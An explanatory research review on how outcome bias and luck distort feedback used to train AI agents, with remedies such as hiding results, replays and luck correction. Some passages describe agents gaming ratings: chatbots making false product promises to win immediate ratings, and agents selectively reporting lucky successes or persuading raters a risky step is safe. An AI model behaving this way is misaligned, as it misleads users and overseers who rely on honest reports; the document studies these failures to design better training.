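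Researchers have to be careful about what counts as abstaining. In one evaluation in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), a separate language model sorted responses into answers, abstentions and claims that the question was unanswerable. The last group matters because a model that calls a difficult question unanswerable is, rather than admitting ignorance, making a claim that may be wrong, as an answer may be.

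### Do attitudes to risk change with training?

Gambles with stated odds measure attitudes to risk more directly than quiz questions do. A clean experiment would give one model the same gambles, in the same words, before and after training on human preferences. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) comes close by testing both chat models and a base model, which has learned only to predict text. Some of its choices are between a guaranteed £0 and an even chance of winning or losing money. But the chat models had to mark their choice with tags, while the base model completed a sentence that began "Between these two options, I would choose Option". A difference between their choices could therefore come from the format or from any part of the chat models' extra training.

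Context can also affect a model's choices. In *Mimicry without understanding* (2026), researchers asked ChatGPT and Qwen to choose between sure amounts and lotteries in two invented currencies. In another part, they first showed the models experimental results from people who were averse to losses or keen on gains. As the title suggests, a model that turns down a gamble may be repeating what people in its training data or prompt would do, without having learned an attitude to risk from ratings.

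Training can give a model a risk attitude if the examples display it. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on risky choices and found that the models could describe the tendency they had learned, even though the training examples never named it. So a consistent pattern of choices in training can become a general trait. But the researchers selected the risky choices themselves, whereas in outcome-biased training the pattern would first have to emerge from how raters respond to lucky and unlucky outcomes.

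Inconsistent choices can look like an attitude to risk as well. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, separates the two with a parameter α, which measures how closely choices follow expected utility. For two options, the model is

P(choosing the better option) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × difference in expected utility))

With α = 0 the agent chooses at random, and with a very large α it almost always takes the better option. Suppose a risk-neutral agent has an α of 0.1 in the units of BACKUP and BOLD FIX. It skips the backup 40% of the time and applies the patch 45% of the time. This agent is just unreliable, but it could look reckless to someone who saw only BACKUP and timid to someone who saw only BOLD FIX. Raising α to 1 would reduce these figures to 2% and 12% without changing its attitude to risk.

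Helzner applied the method to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two models from 2024, using insurance claims and bets on urns with partly unknown contents. He varied the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more or less random, and detected a structured effect on α in two of the four combinations of model and task. In his simulations, realistic amounts of data on choices under uncertainty gave a good estimate of α but little information about the agent's beliefs and utilities. Adding gambles with known odds narrowed the estimates of utility by less than 1%. Attitude to risk depends on the shape of the utility curve, so a study comparing a model before and after training could easily detect that training had made the model more consistent without showing whether the model had become more willing to gamble.

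### Do AI judges show outcome bias?

AI judges now do much of the rating, so it matters how they react to outcomes. The proper test would use Baron and Hershey's method of giving a judge the same decision and information with two different outcomes. The nearest evidence comes from research on legal responsibility. In 2024, researchers used language models to repeat Kneer and Skoczeń's work on hindsight and blame and, according to Nakayashiki, found much larger effects than in people. This is a reason to test current judges of agents, but it doesn't show how strongly they react to outcomes, because the models tested were chat models from 2023 judging short stories about humans.

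A test for hindsight bias has to separate it from legitimate updating, because a model should revise its probability for an event once it learns whether the event happened. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) does this with several versions of each question. In one version, the model makes a forecast. In others, it is told the outcome and asked to reconstruct the forecast it would have made, with or without an instruction to set the outcome aside. In a further version, it is told the outcome and asked how likely that outcome is, and the correct answer is 100%. Only the shift between the real forecast and the reconstructed ones can count as hindsight bias. Even this shift is hard to interpret, because the situations come from a public dataset that may have been in the models' training data.

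A more basic problem is that judges of agents often see too little. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated customer-support desk and inserted faults into correct runs. In one type of fault, the agent issued a refund without checking whether the customer was eligible. If the customer was entitled to a full refund, the amount and the final reply were still right. This resembles a run of BACKUP in which the agent skipped the backup and nothing went wrong.

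One judge, a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, received only the customer's request and the final reply. In the four categories of fault that left the reply unchanged, it flagged 34–76% of the faulty runs and exactly the same share of the matching correct runs, so its flags did not distinguish between them. When the same model was given each step and instructions to check it, it flagged every one of these faults and none of 100 correct runs.

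Another comparison is closer to a test of outcome bias. When the judge saw every step but had to assess only the reply, it flagged runs with these faults 69 percentage points more often than correct runs. When it was told to check every step, the gap was 100 points. The judge therefore made less use of evidence about the agent's decisions when asked about the result. This may reflect the instructions rather than bias, since the judge was asked to assess only the reply. The support desk was also deterministic, so careful agents never failed through bad luck.

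*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) applies an existing catalogue of biases to 15 AI judges. The entry closest to outcome bias is "fallacy oversight", which means ignoring errors in the reasoning and looking only at whether the final result is correct. A judge with this bias would approve of a lucky success. The definition doesn't cover the opposite error of condemning sound reasoning because chance produced a bad result, though that error matters just as much for an agent's attitude to risk.

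### Labelling decisions by what followed

Current training pipelines label decisions by their results. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Davinci-Tool*, trained a model to use software tools in simulated environments that they could restore to an earlier state. They let the model complete a task, then returned to up to ten points along the way and compared the original decision at each point with two alternatives. The model continued from each decision to the end of the task, and a program checked whether the final result met every requirement. If one decision led to a pass and another to a failure, the researchers trained the model to prefer the first. This method produced 1,150 such pairs of decisions.

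Yuan and colleagues based each label on a single continuation. They limited the effect of chance by starting every alternative from the same state and having the model always take its most probable next step. Repeating a continuation would therefore give the same label if the environment had no randomness of its own. But the label still depends on the model's later behaviour, so it is wrong when the model blunders after a sound decision or happens to recover from a poor one.

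If the environment involved real chance, labels from single continuations would often be wrong. Suppose one decision leads to a pass 90% of the time and another 80% of the time. Only the better decision would pass in 18% of comparisons, and only the worse one in 8%. The method discards the rest as ties, so about 31% of the remaining pairs would favor the worse decision. A developer comparing pass rates would need about 68 continuations from each decision to identify the better one 95% of the time.

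These errors are mostly noise, because the decision that passes more often still wins more of the pairs. The bias comes from what the checker counts as a pass. If it fails the agent only for a lost database or a failed repair, then ties aside, the backup wins every pair in BACKUP and the patch wins every pair in BOLD FIX. The agent would learn caution in both, but caution is right only in BACKUP. As with a thumbs up, a stricter requirement could make the agent gamble instead.

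The published results show no clear shift towards recklessness or caution. Training on the pairs raised the model's average scores on three benchmarks by 2.2 to 3.4 points. Two categories of one benchmark, BFCL, are relevant to recklessness because they withhold a parameter or tool that the task requires, and the agent has to notice this instead of pressing on. The score rose from 47.0 to 55.0 when a parameter was missing and fell from 63.0 to 61.5 when a tool was missing. Both categories measure competence, so even a large change would not by itself reveal an attitude to risk.

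Other pipelines label whole runs. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *OffSeeker*, trained a research agent that searches the web. An AI evaluator scored several runs of each task for logical consistency, factual correctness and overall quality. The researchers paired each of the two best runs with each of the two worst, giving about 21,000 pairs in total. Because the score covers the reasoning as well as the answer, its outcome weight is probably below 1. But choosing the extremes also selects for luck. Suppose a developer used the same pairing on eight runs of BACKUP, four with a backup and four without, and ranked them by result alone. All four pairs would favour skipping the backup 81% of the time. Pairs would favour making the backup only if at least three of the four unprotected databases were lost.

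A judge can assess an agent's conduct without that assessment directly affecting training. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), the judge sees the full record of a run and has to consider side effects, repeated actions and efficiency before deciding whether the agent succeeded. The developers keep a run for training only if the judge marks it successful, whatever the judge's other answers, so those answers can influence the agent only by affecting the decision about success.

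In *Counsel* (2026), by contrast, an AI judge evaluates each step using only what the agent knew at the time and what it did, without seeing what happened next. Such a judge could criticise an agent for skipping a backup even if the database survived, and could not penalise an agent for a sensible repair attempt that failed through bad luck. Its verdicts would depend on how well it estimates the odds, since it has no later result to correct it.

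## How can luck be taken out of the feedback?

The simplest remedy is to collect the rating before anyone knows the result. A rater who sees that an agent skipped a backup, but not whether the database survived, can't reward luck. Brownback and Kuhn tested this in *Understanding Outcome Bias* (2019) with 266 students who played a game for money in pairs.

One player, the agent, had $13. The other, the principal, won $6 if a six-sided die landed on one of her winning numbers. She started with one winning number, and the agent could buy her up to four more for 50 cents each. She always saw how many he had bought. She could then punish him, paying 25 cents for each dollar she took away, up to $4.

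### Hiding the result

When principals saw the roll before deciding, a win reduced the punishment by 67 cents on average, and each number the agent had bought reduced it by 36 cents. Luck therefore counted for nearly as much as two purchased numbers. When principals decided before seeing the roll, each purchased number reduced the punishment by 57 cents. Brownback and Kuhn write in their introduction that this made punishment twice as responsive to effort, but the increase was 58% by their own estimates and only marginally significant (p = 0.08). Hiding the roll removed luck, but it may not have made principals respond much more to effort.

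Principals could keep luck out of their judgments by not looking at the roll before punishing, but few did so when looking was free. About 90% looked in that case, and 30% looked even when they had to pay 25 cents. Ninety-nine online participants with no stake in the game also judged the agents. They punished agents 28 cents less after a win and 20 cents less for each number the agent had bought. Relative to the weight they gave effort, they were as biased by the outcome as the principals.

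The agents understood and exploited the bias. When they could choose whether the principal saw the roll, they revealed 85% of wins and 46% of losses, and 64% were willing to pay to reveal a win. Revealing a win reduced their punishment by about 44 cents, while revealing a loss made no significant difference.

AI agents often write the summary that a rater reads, which gives them similar control over what the rater sees. Training on the ratings could teach an agent to mention lucky successes and leave out failures. Raters are unlikely to solve this themselves, since Loewenfeld's principals kept their perverse incentives even after seeing them laid out, so the developer has to decide what raters see.

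Luck also changed what people believed about the agent. Another 100 participants saw one choice by an agent and one roll, then guessed how many numbers he bought on average over the whole session. Their guesses were 0.16 higher after a win and 0.46 higher for each number he had bought in the round they saw. A rater who knows which agent produced a run might let luck in one run affect their rating of the next. Mixing unlabelled runs from several agents would make this harder.

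### Showing the odds

Raters who don't see the result have to judge the decision by its odds, which they may not know. Kneer and Skoczeń tested several ways of reducing hindsight bias and found two promising: having an expert state the probability of harm, and having people consider how else things could have turned out. A rater of BACKUP could read that 5% of such changes destroy the database. Stating the odds corrects raters' beliefs about them but may not remove outcome bias, so it works best if the result stays hidden.

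Raters could also see the spread of possible results instead of a single one. Tung and colleagues propose this for robots, because raters usually see only one path for each action, although the same action can end in many ways. They represented each action by the results of 50 simulations. For BACKUP, a typical display of 50 results would show two or three lost databases, but 8% of displays would show none. For a disaster that happens once in 1,000 runs, 95% of displays would show none, so the display would need to state the probability or include the disaster on purpose. But people tend to give rare events too much weight when they read the odds, so stating the probability could replace one distortion with another.

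### Asking about the decision

A developer can change how raters judge the display without changing the display itself. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to get people to compare paths in their delivery game by either partial return or regret. They displayed the chosen measure next to each path, taught people to calculate it, or reworded the question. The table shows whether people's choices moved towards the intended measure when compared with those of a control group.

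| Method | People per group | Towards partial return | Towards regret | Did chance affect the task? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display the measure | 39–43 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) | No |
| Teach it, same game | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) | No |
| Teach it, then switch to a new game | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No | No |
| Reword the question | 9 | Slightly (p < 0.05) | Slightly, not significant | No |
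| Reword the question, random tunnels | 10 | Not tested | Slightly, not significant | Yes |

Showing people the measure is only a test of principle, because a developer would need to know the true rewards to calculate it. Teaching people to calculate it is more practical, but those who learned to calculate regret didn't apply it in a new game. They reported more trouble concentrating than those who learned partial return, and they had less room to improve because the control group's choices already fitted regret fairly well.

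Only the tunnel experiment is directly relevant to luck. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect in that experiment, and by a simple count of matching choices it moved people slightly away from regret. Asking "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to favour the change in expected return but significantly moved people towards regret. Each group had ten people, so neither result is strong evidence about which wording a developer should use.

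The successful lessons might also fail when outcomes depend on chance. In the games without chance, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught regret using the formula for the change in expected return, which is easier to calculate and is equivalent to regret in those games. In BACKUP, raters trained this way would prefer a lucky run without a backup to a run with a backup.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting judgements of both partial return and regret, since the first show that winning a lottery is better than losing it, and the second show that buying the ticket was a mistake. For BACKUP, the developer could ask people how bad it is to lose the database and, separately, whether skipping the backup was sensible. The developer could then use the known odds to check the second answer against the first.

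Regret also has a weakness, because it assumes the agent will act as well as possible afterwards. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver, but an agent trained on that preference might drive off the edge. Similarly, part of the 5% risk in BACKUP could come from the agent's own mistakes. If a perfect agent would lose the database in only 0.5% of runs, a rater who assumed perfection would put the expected loss at 0.5 and approve of skipping the backup.

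Dandekar and colleagues found that changing raters' beliefs about the agent's abilities significantly changed their preferences. They also showed theoretically that, for one-step clips and noiseless raters, if a rater misjudges the value of one action by δ, the trained policy's expected return falls by at most δ / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount applied to each further step of reward. With γ = 0.9, this limit is ten times the error. Telling raters how often the agent makes mistakes is therefore as important as telling them how often the environment fails.

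### Replaying the decision

Developers can also reduce the effect of luck without relying on raters to ignore it. If they can reset the environment, they can repeat the same decision many times and average the results. Averaging n replays divides the standard deviation by √n, so 100 replays reduce it from 21.8 to 2.2 for skipping the backup.

A developer who can control the source of luck needs far fewer. In BACKUP, two replays are enough, one with the fault forced to occur and one with it prevented. Weighting their results by the true odds gives

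0.05 × (−100) + 0.95 × 0 = −5

which is exactly the expected return of skipping the backup. The same approach works for a disaster that happens once in a million runs, which ordinary replays would almost never show.

However, the simulator's odds have to be roughly right. If it destroys the database in less than 1% of runs, skipping the backup scores better on average than making it, and more replays only increase confidence in the wrong answer. Many real tasks also can't be reset, because a customer has already read the email or a market has moved. In those cases, averaging over clusters of similar runs, as ESPER does, can replace replays if the clusters separate the agent's behaviour from its luck.

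### Subtracting the luck

Researchers can also estimate how much luck contributed to a single run and subtract it. In *Skill or Luck?*, Pan and Schölkopf (2024) define the luck in a step as the value of the state the environment randomly moved to minus the average value of the states it could have moved to. They show that the return of any run is exactly the sum of three parts: the average return from the starting state, the effect of the agent's actions (skill) and the effect of the environment's randomness (luck).

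If the values assume the best possible behaviour, the skill in each step is Q*(state, action) − V*(state), which is regret with the sign reversed. Without discounting, the formula becomes

return = V*(start) − total regret + total luck

| Run of BACKUP | Return | V*(start) | Regret | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the backup | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Skips it, nothing goes wrong | 0 | −1 | 4 | +5 |
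| Skips it, loses the database | −100 | −1 | 4 | −95 |

Subtracting the luck gives both runs without a backup a score of −5. The luck averages zero (0.95 × 5 − 0.05 × 95 = 0), so subtracting it removes noise without changing the average score.

The method is hard to apply because it needs the odds of every transition. Pan and Schölkopf trained a neural network to learn them, and tested the method on simple arcade games with known rewards, not on human ratings. In poker, the odds of the cards are known exactly. *AIVAT* (2016) introduced a correction for luck in such games that cuts the standard deviation of results to a third, so researchers need about a tenth as many games to reach the same conclusion. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) describes an experiment in which the poker program Pluribus lost money overall against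 five professionals at a time, but the correction showed that it had played better than they did.

Such a correction keeps the average score right even if the developer misjudges the value of an outcome, but not if the developer misjudges the odds. Suppose a developer of BACKUP knows the odds but thinks that losing the database is worth −60 instead of −100. After the correction, an uneventful run without a backup scores −3 and a lost database scores −43. The average is still −5, and the standard deviation falls from 21.8 to 8.7. Now suppose the developer has the value right but believes the database is lost once in 200 runs. Both runs then score −0.5, so the agent learns to skip the backup, and the corrected scores contain no sign that the odds are wrong.

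A developer could also use the correction to reach almost any conclusion. Kim and Sandholm took 10,000 hands from the Pluribus experiment and chose the value estimates after seeing the results. When they chose the estimates that minimised the variance, all 14 players appeared to win more than 2,000 units per hand. They can't all have won, because one player's gain is another's loss, and even 100 units per hand is an immense win rate. With other choices, they could produce overwhelming statistical evidence either that Pluribus had won or that it had lost. They conclude that researchers must fix the value estimates before they see the data. The same applies to a developer who fits a model of luck to the runs being judged, because the developer could then attribute any failure to bad luck.

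### Correcting the ratings afterwards

Some ratings already exist, given by people who knew the result. Wang, Stelmakh and colleagues (2020), in *Debiasing Evaluations That are Biased by Evaluations*, developed a correction for students who rate courses more highly when they get better grades, and for authors who rate reviewers more highly when their papers are accepted. They assume that

rating = true quality + bias due to the outcome + noise

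The method requires only the order of the biases, not their size: a student with a higher grade has at least as much upward bias as one with a lower grade. It finds the qualities and biases that best fit the ratings while keeping this order. A penalty on large biases determines how much of the variation is treated as bias and how much as noise. With an infinite penalty, the method averages the ratings. Wang and colleagues choose the penalty by testing how well each setting predicts ratings they held back.

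In BACKUP, the bias would be most favourable for an uneventful run without a backup, less so for a run with one, and least for a lost database. If the outcome weight λ is 0.5 and raters judge decision quality correctly, the uneventful run gets −2.5 and the backup −1. The uneventful run is rated lower despite its more favourable bias, so skipping the backup must be the worse decision. This holds for any λ below 0.8. Above that, the ratings depend too little on what raters thought of the decision for the correction to recover it. The uneventful run gets the higher rating, and the order of the biases no longer shows which decision was better.

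The method can also remove fair differences in ratings. Some students get good grades because the course taught them well, so their higher ratings are fair. Similarly, the method can't distinguish outcome bias from a rater's fair inference that an agent was careless. Wang and colleagues supported the method with proofs and with experiments on synthetic and partly synthetic data, but none of the experiments involved agents.

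### Luck or promises

A rater who can't see the result has to rely on a forecast of it, and the agent may be able to influence that forecast. The shopping chatbots studied by Liang and colleagues could do this because they saw every feature of three products, while the simulated customer had to ask about them.

In hindsight simulation, the researchers' alternative to immediate ratings, a larger language model simulates the outcome of the purchase before the customer gives a rating. The researchers measured true utility as −1 if the customer bought a product without the required feature, 0 if the customer bought nothing, and otherwise the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid. The table shows the results for one chatbot, based on Llama 2.

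| When the customer rated the chatbot | Average rating (−1 to 1) | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Straight away | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After a result simulated by the larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After a result simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

The chatbot trained on immediate ratings had nearly perfect ratings but left customers worse off than if they had bought nothing. A newer model showed the same pattern in the study with 200 people. Its true utility was −0.16 after training on immediate ratings and 0.43 after training with hindsight. Once these people learned what they had bought, they rated the version trained on immediate ratings 2.65 out of 5 and the version trained with hindsight 3.71.

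The simulated results helped because the chatbot's claims couldn't affect them. A chatbot that falsely promises an 8K screen can raise a customer's hopes without changing the result of a simulation that ignores the conversation. The simulated results didn't have to be very accurate, as the last row of the table shows.

Waiting longer before collecting the rating leaves less room for promises but more for luck. Liang and colleagues proved that if the rater sees N steps of consequences, ignoring everything later changes the difference in value between two policies by at most

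γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. But in a stochastic environment, each of those 40 extra steps would be another chance for something unrelated to the agent to go wrong.

One of the two dangers calls for a high outcome weight and the other for a low one. Suppose an agent in BACKUP can persuade the rater that skipping the backup carries no risk, so that the rater values the decision at 0 instead of −5. The table shows the outcome weights at which the agent would still learn to make the backup, if training averages the scores of many runs.

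| What the rater believes | Rating scale | Outcome weights that favour the backup |
|---|---|---|
| The true odds | Matches true value | Any |
| The true odds | Stops at −10 | Below 0.89 |
| Skipping is safe | Matches true value | Above 0.2 |
| Skipping is safe | Stops at −10 | None |

If raters compare single runs, persuading them is enough to make skipping the backup win, however much weight they give to outcomes, because they prefer the uneventful run 95% of the time. Developers who worry about persuasion therefore need to include results in the feedback and either average them or preserve their true size.

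The number of runs raters have also matters. *Should We Base Moral Judgments on Intentions or Outcomes?* (Tomasik, 2013) argues that judging by outcomes is sometimes the best way to improve performance. It recommends judging by expected value when the judge has strong prior knowledge or when repeated trial and error isn't practical. For AI agents, this favours judging frequent, low-stakes tasks by their results and judging actions that risk rare disasters in advance. Enough runs will average out luck, but they won't remove the bias from promises that win raters over, because it points in the same direction every time.

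Simulating many results for each decision and showing the rater all of them might avoid both dangers, because the agent couldn't influence the forecast and no single lucky result would dominate. The shopping task doesn't test this, since it hardly involved luck. The simulator would also need accurate odds, whereas a weak simulator was good enough for the shopping task.

### Is the raters' caution a mistake?

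All these remedies are designed to make the agent maximise expected return, but raters may have good reasons to want something else. Someone whose business depends on a single database may sensibly pay more than the expected loss to protect it. If a developer treated every departure from maximising expected return as an error, the agent would take risks that its users had rejected.

Unlike outcome bias, a genuine preference about risk exists before the rater knows the result. But raters' attitudes toward risk before the result can also reflect mistakes, such as giving a small probability too much weight.

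Tung and colleagues modelled these attitudes with cumulative prospect theory, a description of how people choose between gambles. It measures gains and losses from a reference point, such as what the person expected to have. In its simplest form:

value of a gain of size x = x^α

value of a loss of size x = −k × x^η

weight given to a probability p = exp(−(−ln p)^γ)

k measures how much more heavily losses count than gains, and γ is an exponent, not a discount factor, that gives small probabilities too much weight when it is below 1. One set of simulated raters used values that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had estimated from people's choices: 0.88 for α and η, 2.25 for k, and a γ of 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses.

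With these values, a rater treats the 5% risk in BACKUP like a 12% risk and still prefers the backup. In BOLD FIX, the preference depends on the reference point, even though the possible results and their odds stay the same. If the rater starts from nothing, the bold repair is worth 5.1 and the patch 4.8, so the rater prefers the bold repair. If the rater already counts on the patch's 6 units, the bold repair becomes a chance of gaining 4 or losing 6, which is worth −0.4, so the rater prefers the patch. A developer who wanted to respect this rater's attitude to risk would first have to decide which of the two preferences expressed it.

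Tung and colleagues had simulated raters choose between seven robot movements, such as slowing down or turning left. The raters' preferences depended on the robot's progress, the smoothness of its path, its distance from pedestrians, how far pedestrians had to move aside and the number of collisions. One learning method assumed that raters maximise expected utility. The other estimated the raters' attitude to risk together with what they valued.

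When the raters followed prospect theory, as the second method assumes, that method chose substantially better actions in new scenes, and the first stayed worse even with more data. When the raters maximised expected utility, as the first method assumes, the first did better because the second had more to estimate. All the raters were simulated, so the experiment doesn't show which assumptions fit people. Tung and colleagues leave that to future work.

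The main benefit of the second method is that it separates how raters value results from how they weigh odds. Suppose a rater values results correctly but gives a 5% risk a weight of 12%. A method that assumes the rater weighs odds correctly will overestimate how bad the rater thinks losing the database is, putting it at −237 instead of −100. That makes little difference while the risk stays at 5%. But if the risk rises to 50%, the rater would treat it like a certain loss of 46, while the agent would treat it like a certain loss of 119.

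Separating the rater's values from their distorted probability weights doesn't settle which attitude to risk the agent should have. Tung and colleagues scored each method against the action that the simulated rater would have chosen, which treats the rater's attitude as correct by definition. A developer could instead keep the estimated values and discard the distorted weights, which would suit a company that runs the same task thousands of times. For a user who runs it once, it may be worth keeping the aversion to losses while still discarding the misjudged odds.

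A developer can also set the attitude to risk explicitly. In *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) trained language models on human preferences, using an objective with an adjustable penalty for bad outcomes instead of a simple average. Safety improved, with no statistically significant drop in how often the models' answers were preferred. The variation came from the answers the model competed against, not from luck in an environment, but the same kind of objective could apply to an agent's results.

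One such objective is the average of a chosen share of the results, counting from the worst. In BACKUP, making the backup is better whatever the share. In BOLD FIX, the worst half of the bold repairs average 6, the same as the patch, so an agent judged on any smaller share would apply the patch. Horwitz and colleagues treat the degree of caution as a setting, which a developer could change without collecting new ratings.
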